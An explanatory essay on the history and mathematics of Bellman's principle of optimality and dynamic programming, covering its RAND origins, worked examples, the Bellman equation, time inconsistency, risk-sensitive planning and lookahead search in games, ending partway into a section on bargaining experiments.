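# Bellman's principle of optimality, from RAND to reinforcement learning

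## What does the principle say, and what was it invented for?

The principle of optimality is that, at any point in the best plan for a series of decisions, the remaining decisions must themselves form the best plan from the situation the planner has reached. The American mathematician Richard Bellman (1920–1984) formulated it in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, whose main client was the US Air Force. He used it to build dynamic programming, a method that solves the last decision first and works back to the present. The method soon spread beyond the military. Golomb's *Richard E. Bellman* lists uses from spacecraft guidance and network routing to speech recognition and pest control. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from trial and reward, uses the same recursion.

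A road trip is enough to show the idea. If the fastest route from Lisbon to Warsaw runs through Lyon, then its second half is the fastest route from Lyon to Warsaw. Were there a faster one, the driver could join it to the Lisbon–Lyon stretch and beat a route that nothing was supposed to beat. (This assumes, among other things, that the time from Lyon onward does not depend on how the driver got there.)

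In this theory, the *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can still happen and how the planner will value it. For the driver, it includes the position, the fuel and perhaps the hour, but not the colour of the car. A *decision* moves the planner from one state to another, often partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each state, rather than a fixed list of actions. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the planner can expect from that state onward by following the policy, and the *optimal value* is the highest that any policy achieves. Many problems also need a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the planner multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 two steps away counts as 81 today.

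In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, an address to the American Mathematical Society, Bellman (1954) stated the principle as a property of any optimal policy. Whatever the starting state and the first decisions, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that those first decisions produce. As worded, the principle applies even when the first decisions were poor, so the planner must still do the best possible from the resulting state.

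### From schedules to policies

Bellman came to the subject almost by accident in the summer of 1949, when he was consulting at RAND for extra money. He was a tenured associate professor at Stanford who liked number theory. In a passage from his autobiography, reprinted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, he asks a RAND colleague, Ed Paxson, what the organisation was interested in. Paxson suggested multistage decision processes, in which each choice changes the situation for the next.

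Such a problem is hard to solve the obvious way, by working out what every possible sequence of decisions would yield and picking the best, because there are so many sequences. Bellman (1956), in *Dynamic Programming*, gives the example of a process with ten stages and two decisions at each, which makes a single problem in twenty variables. If each decision has just ten options, there are 100 combinations at every stage and 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, complete plans.

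Bellman's way out was to ask for less. Someone in the middle of a process does not need the whole list of future decisions, only a way to determine the present one from the present state. So instead of one search over twenty variables, Bellman proposed a search over two, repeated at each stage. Suppose the process can be in any of 1,000 states. Then ten stages, 1,000 states and 100 combinations come to a million small comparisons, which is a modest job for a computer. (The number of states can itself get out of hand, and often does.)

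This changes what counts as a solution. Early in the 1954 address, Bellman still defines a policy as a sequence of decisions, but a page later he treats it as a rule that determines each decision from the current state. The second meaning lasted. It matters most where chance plays a part, because a list of decisions drawn up in advance can't adjust to unexpected outcomes.

Bellman named the principle because he noticed that he kept using the same step to derive his equations. By his own account, when his colleague Oliver Gross objected that the principle was not rigorous, he answered, "Of course not. It's not even precise." He thought a good principle should guide the intuition. Rigour had to come from separate proofs that particular equations have solutions and that a best policy exists.

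### Predecessors, a rival and a doubtful story

Others had used the step before it had a name, including in the first two works listed in the bibliography of the 1954 address. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick (1949) studied when a statistician who collects data piece by piece should stop, and Arrow, Ted Harris and Jacob Marschak (1951) studied how large a stock to keep when demand is uncertain. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, finds that both works define the best result with N stages to go in terms of the best result with N − 1. Klein also points to Pierre Massé, a French hydroelectric engineer who worked during the war on how much water to release from reservoirs each month. Massé's rule weighed the use of a little more water now against the expected use of the same water later. On this account, Bellman's contribution was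 to see that what others had used to solve individual problems was a general method.

Bellman also had a rival at RAND, Rufus Isaacs, who worked there from 1948 to 1954 on pursuit games, such as a missile chasing an evading aircraft. *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography on the history of mathematics website MacTutor, quotes his later statement that his 1951 report *Games of Pursuit* already contained a "tenet of transition". Isaacs regarded Bellman's principle, which came up a little later in the RAND seminars, as a special case of this tenet. *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control* (Pesch and Plail, 2012) recounts an exchange at one of those seminars. Isaacs said his own methods would also solve the problem Bellman had just presented, and Bellman denied it. The two repeated themselves until Isaacs quoted Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, in which a character called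 the Bellman claims that whatever he says three times is true.

Isaacs was not impartial, but his claim had some basis. Breitner, who surveyed the early papers, finds rudimentary precursors of dynamic programming in the 1951 report. This supports the claim that Isaacs had the idea independently, but also suggests that he had not yet worked it out. Pesch and Plail trace Bellman's equation further back, to the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory's work in 1926. Isaacs later explained the matter as parallel development, which seems about right.

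The best-known story about dynamic programming, Bellman's account of how he named it, does not fit the dates. In his autobiography, published in 1984, Bellman says that he had to find a name in the autumn of 1950, and that he wanted to hide his mathematical work from the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, who had a pathological hatred of the word "research". He chose "dynamic" partly because nobody can use it as an insult, and the result was "something not even a Congressman could object to". But Wilson took office only in January 1953, and Bellman had already used the name in the title of a 1952 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so fear of Wilson cannot explain the choice. Bellman may well have attached a later annoyance to an earlier decision.

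Other parts of the story are better supported. According to Klein, "programming" was the military's ordinary word for drawing up plans of action well before anyone used it for writing computer code. "Planning" was associated with communism and fascism, and RAND's consultants sometimes used euphemisms instead.

### Two gold mines

The example that first showed Bellman what his method could do was also worded euphemistically. Someone owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one machine. Each time the machine is used in a mine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold still there, or extracts nothing and breaks permanently. The owner must decide where to use the machine, and in what order.

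Bellman wrote in his autobiography that the problem arose in "multi-strike analysis". Atomic bombs were scarce at the time, so the Air Force wanted to know how to allocate them over repeated attacks. Klein explains that the machine stands for a bomber carrying an atomic bomb past anti-aircraft fire, and the gold for the damage to two targets. Presenting the problem as one about gold mines made the mathematics publishable.

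Suppose each mine holds 100 units of gold. Anaconda yields 20% of its gold with probability 0.9, and Bonanza yields 50% with probability 0.6. If the owner can use the machine only once, Bonanza is better, because its expected yield is 0.6 × 50 = 30 units, compared with 0.9 × 20 = 18 for Anaconda.

Now let there be two uses. Backward induction means solving the last decision first, for every state in which the owner might then be, and only afterwards the decision before it. With an intact machine and one use left, the possibilities are these:

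| Gold left in Anaconda and Bonanza | Expected yield of Anaconda | Expected yield of Bonanza | Best last use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 100 (after a success in Anaconda) | 14.4 | 30 | Bonanza |
| 100 and 50 (after a success in Bonanza) | 18 | 15 | Anaconda |

The owner can now compare the two first moves. Starting with Anaconda yields an expected 18 immediately and, if the machine survives, a state worth 30, for an expected total of 18 + 0.9 × 30 = 45. Starting with Bonanza yields an expected 30 immediately and a smaller chance of reaching a state worth 18, for an expected total of 30 + 0.6 × 18 = 40.8. So the owner should start with Anaconda, although Bonanza was the better choice when only one use remained. With three uses, the same calculation gives 55.26 for starting with Anaconda and 48.9 for starting with Bonanza.

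Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, found a short rule for the case in which the owner can go on until the machine breaks. Write x and y for the gold in the two mines, p and q for the chances that the machine survives a use in Anaconda or Bonanza, and r and s for the fractions it extracts. Compare two plans that differ only in the order of the first two uses. Anaconda then Bonanza yields prx + pqsy, and Bonanza then Anaconda yields qsy + pqrx. Either way the machine survives both uses with probability pq and leaves the same gold in the ground, so everything that comes later cancels out. What remains is a simple test: use Anaconda if

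prx / (1 − p) > qsy / (1 − q),

and Bonanza if the inequality runs the other way. Each side is the expected yield of a use divided by the chance that it ends the whole operation.

In the example, Anaconda scores 18 / 0.1 = 180 and Bonanza 30 / 0.4 = 75. Each success in Anaconda lowers its score by a fifth, to 144, 115.2, 92.2 and then 73.7. The owner should therefore use the machine there four times, if it lasts, and then move to Bonanza. The 1954 address mistakenly prints the rule with 1 − r and 1 − s in the denominators. This would give 22.5 for Anaconda and 60 for Bonanza, so the owner would start at the wrong mine.

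Bellman remarked that he had never before met an equation whose solution was easier to state as an action than as a formula for the unknown function. He also pointed out that the ratio fails in some more complicated versions of the problem, citing a counterexample by Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro. Backward induction still works in those versions because it doesn't depend on the ratio.

### The Bellman equation

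The calculation with the mines fits on one line. Let f(x, y) be the greatest expected amount of gold that the owner can still extract with a working machine. Then

f(x, y) = max { p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)], q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)] }.

The first expression in the braces is for Anaconda and the second is for Bonanza. Mathematicians call this a functional equation because the unknown, f, is a function, not a number. The f on the right side applies the principle of optimality, since the owner values each choice assuming that every later choice will be optimal.

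The general form, which textbooks now call the Bellman equation, is

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)].

The letters have new meanings here. V(s) is the optimal value of the state s, a is an available action, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. In words, the value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the average discounted value of the next state. The mining problem is a special case in which the state includes whether the machine works, a broken machine has value zero, and γ is 1. It needs no separate discount because the risk of breakage already reduces future value, by a factor of 0.9 for each use in Anaconda and 0.6 for each use in Bonanza.

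A civilian example comes from the economist John Rust, who in 1987 studied how the superintendent of a bus workshop decides when to replace engines. QuantEcon, an online economics textbook, presents a version in which the state is the mileage. Replacing the engine costs money and resets the mileage to zero, while waiting saves the money but risks a breakdown. The equation has one term for each action, and the best action at a given mileage is the one with the larger term.

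If the horizon, the number of decisions still to come, is finite, one can compute the values backward from the last decision, as with the mines. If there is no last decision, the same unknown V appears on both sides of the equation, so this method doesn't work. Bellman's remedy was to put a guess for V on the right, compute the left, put the result back on the right, and repeat. For a class of equations that includes the one for the mines, Bellman and Lehman proved that this process converges to the only bounded solution, provided the chance of continuing after each step stays below some fixed number less than 1.

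If we know the optimal values, we can find a best action in each state by comparing the terms in the brackets. We can also compute the optimal values from an optimal policy by following it.

### Three habits of planning

Even people who will never solve a functional equation can use the principle in planning. Its first lesson is to make a rule instead of a schedule. In the mines as described, a schedule does equally well, because the only possible surprise ends the operation. But Bellman and Lehman also considered machines that may extract nothing and yet survive. Suppose there is a small chance of this, and it happens once during the first four uses of Anaconda. An operator following the schedule would still move to Bonanza for the fifth use. One following the rule would compare the scores again and stay at Anaconda, which is still the better mine because it now holds 51.2 units instead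 of 41. Engineers call this feedback control. A thermostat, for example, responds to the temperature in the room instead of following a timetable. Bellman admitted that he took several years to notice that his policies were feedback control.

It also follows that one should judge a move by both its immediate yield and the position it leaves. With two uses left, choosing Anaconda gives an immediate expected yield of 18 units, against 30 for the alternative. But its expected later yield is higher by more than that difference, 27 against 10.8, mostly because the machine is more likely to survive for the second use.

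The last habit is to count the past only where it has changed the state. The gold already extracted from Anaconda matters because it leaves less to extract. The equation doesn't include what the owner paid for the machine or the effort that went into a mine that turned out badly. Economists call these sunk costs, and the advice to ignore them follows directly from the principle, because two owners in the same state have the same prospects, however they got there.

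The advice depends on the state including everything relevant to the remaining decisions. Bellman and Lehman considered an owner who cares about something other than the expected total, and in general the state must then include the amount already mined as well as x and y. Suppose the owner needs 35 units to pay a debt and has no use for more. One use of the machine remains, and the mines hold 80 and 100 units. With 20 units already in hand, Anaconda is the better choice, since its 16 units are enough and arrive with probability 0.9. With nothing in hand, the owner should choose Bonanza, because its 50 units would cover the debt and Anaconda's 16 would not. The gold in the ground is the same in both cases, but the 20 units in hand affect what the owner still needs, unlike the price of the machine.

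## When is the rest of the best plan not itself best?

The proof of the principle generalizes the road-trip argument. The *remainder* of a policy is the part that the planner still has to carry out from a given state. If an optimal policy could lead to a state from which a better remainder existed, switching to it would improve the whole policy, which is impossible because the policy was already optimal.

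The exchange relies on three conditions. First, the better remainder must be available, and worth the same, however the planner reached the state, so the state has to record everything about the past that affects either. Second, an improvement in the remainder must also improve the whole plan. Third, whoever judges the remainder later must have the same objective as whoever drew up the plan. In *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality*, Sniedovich (1986) argues that writers on dynamic programming misconstrued the principle because they overlooked the special features of the model for which Bellman stated it.

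The conditions hold in the standard case, where the planner maximises an expected sum of discounted rewards and the state is complete. Light (2026), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, gives a proof for this case that rests on two properties of the Bellman equation. If the value of every possible next state rises, the value of the present state cannot fall. If all those values rise by the same amount c, the value of the present state rises by exactly γc. So each time the planner applies the equation to two different guesses for V, the gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous size, and both approach the same solution. The proof needs no further conditions when the number of states is finite and rewards are bounded. When states are continuous, such as prices or stock levels, it also needs a near-best rule that is regular enough for its expected rewards to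 be well defined.

With some other objectives, the rest of an optimal plan need not be optimal. A lorry driver who wants the route with the most headroom cares only about its lowest bridge. If the lowest bridge in the first half of the route has a clearance of 4 metres, it makes no difference whether the lowest in the second half has 4.2 metres or 5. A route with the 4.2-metre bridge can therefore be optimal although its second half is not the best available. This does little harm, since the driver loses nothing by choosing the better second half.

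The rest of an optimal plan can also be suboptimal when improving it would not change the expected total. Porteus (1975), in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*, gives an example in which an optimal policy includes a foolish action in a state that the planner reaches with probability zero. Piunovskiy (2009), in *When Bellman's Principle Fails*, constructs a process whose expected loss is minus infinity whatever the planner does last, so even a bad last action counts as optimal. This cannot happen when losses are bounded.

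### Two legs in four hours

An incomplete state is a more common problem. Suppose a traveller has 4 hours for a journey of two legs. Travelling fast, either leg takes 1 hour and costs 10. Travelling slowly, either leg takes 3 hours, and the first costs 2 while the second costs 4.

| First leg | Second leg | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 2 | 20 |
| Fast | Slow | 4 | 14 |
| Slow | Fast | 4 | 12 |
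| Slow | Slow | 6 | 6, but too late |

The best plan is to go slowly and then fast, at a total cost of 12. If we consider only the traveller's position at the midpoint, the rest of this plan looks like a mistake, because a slow second leg costs 4 and a fast one costs 10. Backward induction on position alone goes wrong in the same way. It gives the midpoint a cost of 4, adds 2 for a slow first leg, and recommends going slowly on both legs, which takes six hours.

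Adding the hours left to the state fixes this. At the midpoint with one hour left, only the fast leg is possible, and the remaining cost is 10. With three hours left, the slow leg is best and costs 4. From the start, going slowly first therefore costs 2 + 10 = 12 and going fast first costs 10 + 4 = 14, so the traveller correctly chooses to go slowly. This leaves one hour at the midpoint, and the fast second leg is the best remainder from that state.

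A state lacks something if two people who reached it by different routes should ever act differently. Here they should, because one has an hour left and the other has three. The mine owner's state would also be incomplete if it left out the gold already in hand, because the owner needed 35 units to pay a debt. Adding the missing information increases the number of states, so a planner who tracks 24 possible numbers of hours at each of ten towns has 240 states to deal with instead of ten.

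### Preferences that change with the date

Even with a complete state, the rest of the best plan may not itself be best if the planner will judge things differently later. Suppose someone gives full weight to immediate rewards and half weight to all later ones, and can have either 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after. Today neither reward is immediate, so the 6 is worth 3 to them and the 10 is worth 5, and they plan to wait for the 10. Tomorrow the 6 will be immediate and worth its full 6, while the 10 will still be worth 5, so they will prefer the 6 even though they have learned nothing new. This is *time inconsistency*: a plan that is best today will not be best by the planner's later judgement.

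The economist Robert Strotz was the first to analyse the problem in detail. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), he imagined a consumer who knows the future perfectly, spreads a fixed stock of goods over time, and weights each date by how far away it is. Strotz proved that the consumer will always confirm the original plan only if the discount rate is constant, meaning that the weight has the form kᵗ, where t is the delay and k is a constant.

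This is because the relative weights of the remaining dates must stay the same as each day passes. With a constant factor of 0.9 per day, the two rewards in the example are worth 5.4 and 8.1 today, and 6 and 9 tomorrow. Both grow by the same proportion, so their order can't change. The discount factor in the Bellman equation is constant in this way.

The result concerns discounting that depends on delay. Strotz contrasts this with a person who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. Extra weight attached to the date itself stays the same as the day approaches, so it causes no inconsistency.

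One remedy for someone who foresees the change of mind is *precommitment*, which means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. The person in the example could put the money in an account that pays out only on the second day. They should be willing to pay for this, because without the account they will end up with the 6, which is worth 3 to them today. Even a locked payment of 7 would be an improvement. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

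The alternative, *consistent planning*, is to choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Suppose someone offers the same person 4 units today in exchange for tomorrow's choice, and no locked account is available. A naive planner turns this down, expecting to wait for the 10, and then takes the 6 tomorrow. A consistent planner foresees taking the 6, which is worth only 3 today, and so accepts the 4. By today's standard, precommitment would yield 5, consistent planning 4 and naivety 3.

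Consistent planning is still a form of backward induction, but it needs two sets of values. The planner predicts tomorrow's choice using tomorrow's preferences, which rank the 6 higher, and then values that choice using today's preferences. The Bellman equation uses the same V to predict the choice and to value it.

Strotz thought precommitment was always the better strategy under certainty. He said it was rare because tastes and opportunities are uncertain, so people will also make sacrifices to keep their options open. A locked account prevents sensible changes of plan as well as weak-willed ones. Consistent planning avoids this problem, but it requires people to forecast their own behaviour accurately.

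His evidence that people discount this way was anecdotal. He pointed to savings clubs with poor returns, and to the US Army's practice of offering volunteers leave starting the day they enlisted, which appealed to people who wanted to join but not just yet. The logic of his argument doesn't depend on how many people discount this way.

Another question is whose judgement should count. Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals", and doubted that respecting the consumer's wishes meant much when those wishes conflicted. He tentatively proposed trusting people's decisions about the future when all the dates involved were far off. Writing in the 1950s, he argued that a person could weigh 1960 against 1970 as well as anyone else could, and should be free to bind themselves if the arrangement started a couple of years later. By this reasoning, a choice made well in advance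 deserves more trust than one made when the 6 is within reach.

### Plans that other people can foresee

A planner whose preferences never change can still be time-inconsistent if other people act on what they expect the planner to do. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this for government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Their example is a flood plain where it would be best for society as a whole if nobody built.

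Suppose the outcome is worth 0 if there are no houses, −5 if there are houses and the government protects them with dams, and −10 if there are houses and no dams. Once houses exist, the government's best choice is to build dams, since −5 is better than −10. People know this, so they build the houses, and society ends up with −5. If the government could rule out dams for good, nobody would build houses, and the outcome would be 0.

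The exchange argument fails here. The best plan is never to build dams, even if houses appear. Once there are houses, the rest of this plan is worth −10, although −5 is available. Porteus's foolish action is also in a state that the plan never reaches, but correcting it does not lower the plan's value. On the flood plain, correcting the rest of the plan changes what people do beforehand. They build houses, which then need dams, and the value of the whole plan falls from 0 to −5.

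Kydland and Prescott put the point in terms of two periods. Write S for the value to society, x₁ for what people do in the first period and π₂ for the policy in the second. A government that decides when the second period arrives takes x₁ as given, and chooses π₂ by its effects from then on. The full effect of π₂ on S has a further part,

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S),

where the second factor includes any consequences of x₁ for later behaviour. Choosing the best action at each point leaves this product out. That does no harm if either factor is zero, as when people's decisions don't depend on the policy they expect. Otherwise the result will generally fall short of the best plan. Short-sightedness is not to blame, since the government may take the entire future into account and still ignore the effect that expectations of its decision have already had.

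Patents raise the same difficulty, but in a state that the best plan does reach. Once an invention exists, society gains most if anyone may use it, so a government that looked only forward would grant no protection. Inventors who expected this would invent less. Inflation is the more controversial application. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that has persuaded everyone to expect stable prices is therefore tempted to inflate a little. People foresee this, so expected inflation rises until the government no longer gains by adding more. The country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment.

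According to Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years*, such cases require two conditions. Private decisions must depend on expected policy, and they must affect others in ways that the people making them do not take into account. On the flood plain, each household enjoys its own house but pays only a small share of the cost of the dams.

A law against building would solve the problem, as would any other binding commitment. Stokey notes that reputation can also solve it if the situation repeats and those involved are patient enough. Suppose a new flood plain opens every year, and people stay away as long as the government has never built a dam for new houses. If someone builds anyway, refusing the dam leads to a loss of 10 that year and none afterwards. Giving in leads to a loss of 5 that year and, because everybody now expects dams, 5 in every later year. With a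 discount factor γ, the losses from giving in add up to 5 / (1 − γ), which is more than 10 if γ is above 0.5. A government this patient will therefore refuse, and since people know it will, they don't build.

### Promises as part of the state

In 1977 Kydland and Prescott concluded that there was no way to apply control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, to economic planning when people form rational expectations. They soon qualified this. *Dynamic Optimal Taxation* (Kydland and Prescott, 1979), a working paper, repeats that time inconsistency rules out the standard methods for finding the best tax plan, but develops a recursive method that avoids this problem. *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1980) reports that Bellman's principle does hold if policy must "rationalize past decisions of private agents". The government may then consider only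 policies that justify what people have already done in expectation of them. If firms invested because they expected a low tax, the government can no longer consider a high one.

In the flood plain example, the state now includes whether the government has promised not to build dams. We assume for now that the government always keeps its promises. Once there are houses, the state is worth −5 without the promise and −10 with it. People build houses unless the government has made the promise. Working backward, the government finds that making the promise leads to 0 and not making it leads to −5. The principle holds again, because never building dams is the best remaining plan that the promise allows.

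Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, develop this idea for a broad class of problems in which present choices depend on what people expect later, including employment contracts and optimal taxation. They state that the solution to the original problem does not satisfy the Bellman equation, so they add a variable that summarises past commitments. They build it from Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the planner would gain if a constraint were slightly looser. If a promise constrained an earlier decision, its multiplier enters the later problem as a weight in the planner's objective, and the planner gives more weight to the people it made promises to. With this variable added, an equation analogous to Bellman's describes the best plan.

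Formally, a promise and the hours left in the two-leg journey both carry forward a restriction created by earlier decisions. Unlike the traveller, though, a government can ignore that restriction by breaking its promise. Adding the promise to the state makes it possible to calculate the best plan, but doesn't give anyone a reason to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott saw little hope that a government would ever implement their plan. They thought it useful mainly as a benchmark for judging what a government without commitment can achieve under different institutions.

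### The average of the worst outcomes

When a planner cares about risk, improving the rest of a plan can also make the whole plan worse. Planners who fear disaster often use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a worst fraction of outcomes set by the *risk level*. At a risk level of 0.05, CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes, and at 1 it is the ordinary expected value.

Suppose a planner receives 200 for winning a coin toss, and for losing it gets a choice between 40 for certain and a gamble that pays 0 or 100 with equal chances. The planner wants the highest CVaR at a level of 0.5, which is the average of the worst half of the outcomes. At the start, the worst half are the outcomes that follow a lost toss. They average 40 with the safe option and 50 with the gamble, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the planner loses the toss and applies the same measure again, the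 worst half of the remaining outcomes averages 0 with the gamble and 40 with the safe option. The safe option is now better by that measure, but switching to it lowers the CVaR of the whole plan from 50 to 40.

One way to restore the recursion is to add the reward so far to the state. CVaR at level α is the largest value, over all thresholds z, of

z − E[max(z − R, 0)] / α,

where R is the total reward. Once z is fixed, only the expected shortfall below z matters, and backward induction can handle this if the planner keeps a running total, much as the owner with the debt did. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this method remains correct. Its drawback is that the running total can take any value on a continuous scale, which makes for a great many states.

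Many researchers therefore preferred to add a running risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the example it starts at 0.5 and becomes 1 after a lost toss, because every outcome from there on belongs to the worst half. At level 1 the planner compares plain averages and correctly chooses to gamble. Others built on this method, including in work on automated driving, but Hau and colleagues proved that it can choose the wrong policy however finely one divides the scale. The method picks the best action for each possible risk level before working out which level applies, but the correct level depends on the policy as a whole. It does work for measuring the risk of a fixed policy that does not depend on the running level.

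Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that no better algorithm could rescue the original hope of one policy for every degree of caution. In their example, a state offers three actions, and the best one depends on the risk level with which the planner began:

| Initial risk level | Running level on reaching the state | Best action |
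|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | a₂ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | a₃ |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | a₁ |

A policy that depends only on the state and the running level would have to take all three actions at once. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each initial risk level of interest.

Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, extend the principle itself to planners whose judgement will change. In their problems the objective shifts with the state, as when an investor's caution depends on their current wealth. They treat the planner as a succession of selves and look for a policy that no self would want to abandon, given what the later ones will do. This is Strotz's consistent planning, in continuous time and with chance events. One value per state is no longer enough, so their version of the principle uses a family of values, one for each reference point from which the future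 can be judged. Discounting at a rate that varies with delay becomes a special case once the state includes the time. The planner will actually carry out the resulting policy, though someone able to bind their later selves could generally do better by today's standard.

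## What can be done when a problem is too large to solve from the end?

Adding missing information to the state, such as the traveller's remaining hours, makes backward induction work again, but every added variable multiplies the number of states. If each variable can take 100 values, two variables give 10,000 states, five give 10 billion and ten give 10²⁰. A computer that handled a billion states per second would take ten seconds to go through the five-variable problem once, but about 3,000 years for the ten-variable one. A computer 100 times faster could handle only one more variable in the same time. Bellman called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

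### Games solved from the end

Board games are a good measure of how far exact solution can go, because the rules are fixed and the state is nearly all on the board. Haworth (2020), in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, reprints a short paper from 1965 in which Bellman applied his principle to chess and checkers. He gave a chess position p the value 1 if White wins with best play on both sides, −1 if White loses and 0 if the game is a draw. With White to move,

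f(p) = max over White's moves of [min over Black's replies of f(p′)],

where p′ is the position after both moves. White assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, and picks a move accordingly.

Bellman admitted that the equation was "useless computationally" for the whole game of chess, so he turned to endings with only kings and pawns. A king can usually go back to the square it came from, but pawn moves and captures can't be undone. As long as only the kings move, there are at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 arrangements, which even a computer of the time could store. Bellman proposed solving one such group of positions at a time, starting with the groups in which the game is almost over and using those results to solve the groups that lead into them. He predicted that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years.

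In 1965 Bellman predicted that checkers would be solved within ten years, but it took 42. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The team worked backward through all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, but these are fewer than one in ten million of the total. They also searched forward from the opening until the lines of play that mattered reached a known result. They could skip most positions because proving that a player can hold a draw requires examining all the opponent's moves, but only one good answer to each.

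The result is less than a full optimal policy. The program can always get at least a draw from the starting position, but if the opponent blunders, the proof may not show how to win. Much of the reduction in computation came from not having to find the best play in every state.

In chess, *endgame tables* record the result of every position with a small number of pieces. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man have completed free tables for up to seven pieces, including the kings, as revoof reported in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Eight pieces allow about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions, some 90 times as many as seven. In *Op1*, an announcement from early 2026, the free chess website Lichess described new tables for 1.3% of the eight-piece positions.

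In each of those 1.3% of positions, at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path on the same file. Neither can reach the far end and become a queen until one side captures something, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known result. This makes it possible to solve these positions without solving the other 98.7%. They also account for about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in games, probably because every game starts with eight such pairs of pawns.

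Lichess does not expect the full set of eight-piece tables soon, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces. Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a forum thread among people who build these tables, estimated that computing White's wins alone would take about three years with 150 large hard disks. De Man, who posts there as syzygy, thought this far too optimistic. He expected the whole job to take a single machine many decades and the results to fill about two million gigabytes.

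### Looking a few moves ahead

The usual substitute is to search a short distance and guess the rest. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could do this. In general, the planner

1. works out which states the available decisions could lead to within a few steps;
2. puts an estimated value on each state at the end of that search;
3. works backward from the estimates, as if they were exact, to find the best first move;
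4. makes only that move, and then repeats the procedure from the state that results.

In chess, the estimate can be as simple as a count of the pieces, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. But this count is badly misleading in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after a queen has taken a defended pawn, the player seems to have won a pawn, although the opponent will take the queen on the next move. Shannon proposed continuing the search until the position is quiet.

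The gold mines show how much even a rough estimate can help. Each mine again holds 100 units, and the owner can continue until the machine breaks. An owner who looks only one use ahead will choose Bonanza, because its expected yield is 30 units against Anaconda's 18. Suppose the owner instead guesses that a machine that survives will extract a quarter of the remaining gold. Anaconda is then worth 18 + 0.9 × 45 = 58.5 and Bonanza 30 + 0.6 × 37.5 = 52.5, so the owner correctly starts with Anaconda. The guess is well below the true figure, which is about 39% after a success in Anaconda, but any guess above a sixth leads to the same first move.

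Another way to get estimates is to take a simple policy and work out what it would yield. Bellman recommended this in the 1954 address, because a policy that chooses the best first move, assuming the old policy will follow, is never worse than the old one. Suppose the owner has always used Bonanza, which is worth 42.9 units from the start. Using Anaconda once and then returning to Bonanza is worth 18 + 0.9 × 42.9 = 56.6, so the old policy can be improved. Estimates can also come from training. *Introduction to Sequential Decision Making* (Bertsekas and Li, 2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines training before play with search during it.

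### What a bad estimate can cost

Suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than ε, and that the planner looks h steps ahead. Because the estimated states are h steps away, discounting reduces each error to at most γʰε. At worst, the best move looks worse than it is by that amount and an inferior move looks better by the same amount. The planner may therefore choose a move that is worse by up to 2γʰε. If this happens at every step, the discounted losses add up to

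2γʰε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the planner loses at most 18 by looking one step ahead and about 7 by looking ten steps ahead. The loss will often be much smaller, because it reaches this limit only if the errors favour the wrong move every time. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, the planner loses nothing, since the order of the options stays the same.

Halving ε halves the limit. With γ = 0.9, looking seven steps further has about the same effect, but if there are ten options at each step, it multiplies the number of sequences to search by ten million. With γ = 0.99, this requires looking 69 steps further. If γ is 1, as in chess, the formula gives no finite limit. *Noncontractive Models*, a chapter from a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas, explains that when neither discounting nor something similar shrinks errors, the standard methods have weaker guarantees and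 need additional assumptions.

In ordinary planning, how well you estimate distant positions matters as much as how far ahead you search. For someone choosing between two jobs, the better choice may depend mostly on what they will be able to do after the first year. An hour with people who have already left each job may tell them more about this than an hour spent refining a month-by-month plan for that year.

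### Do people work backward?

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), Johnson, Camerer and colleagues tested this with a bargaining game. Two players have $5 to divide. The first player proposes a split, and if the second rejects it, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and the second player makes the next proposal. If that is rejected, the first player proposes a split of $1.25. After a third rejection, neither player gets anything.

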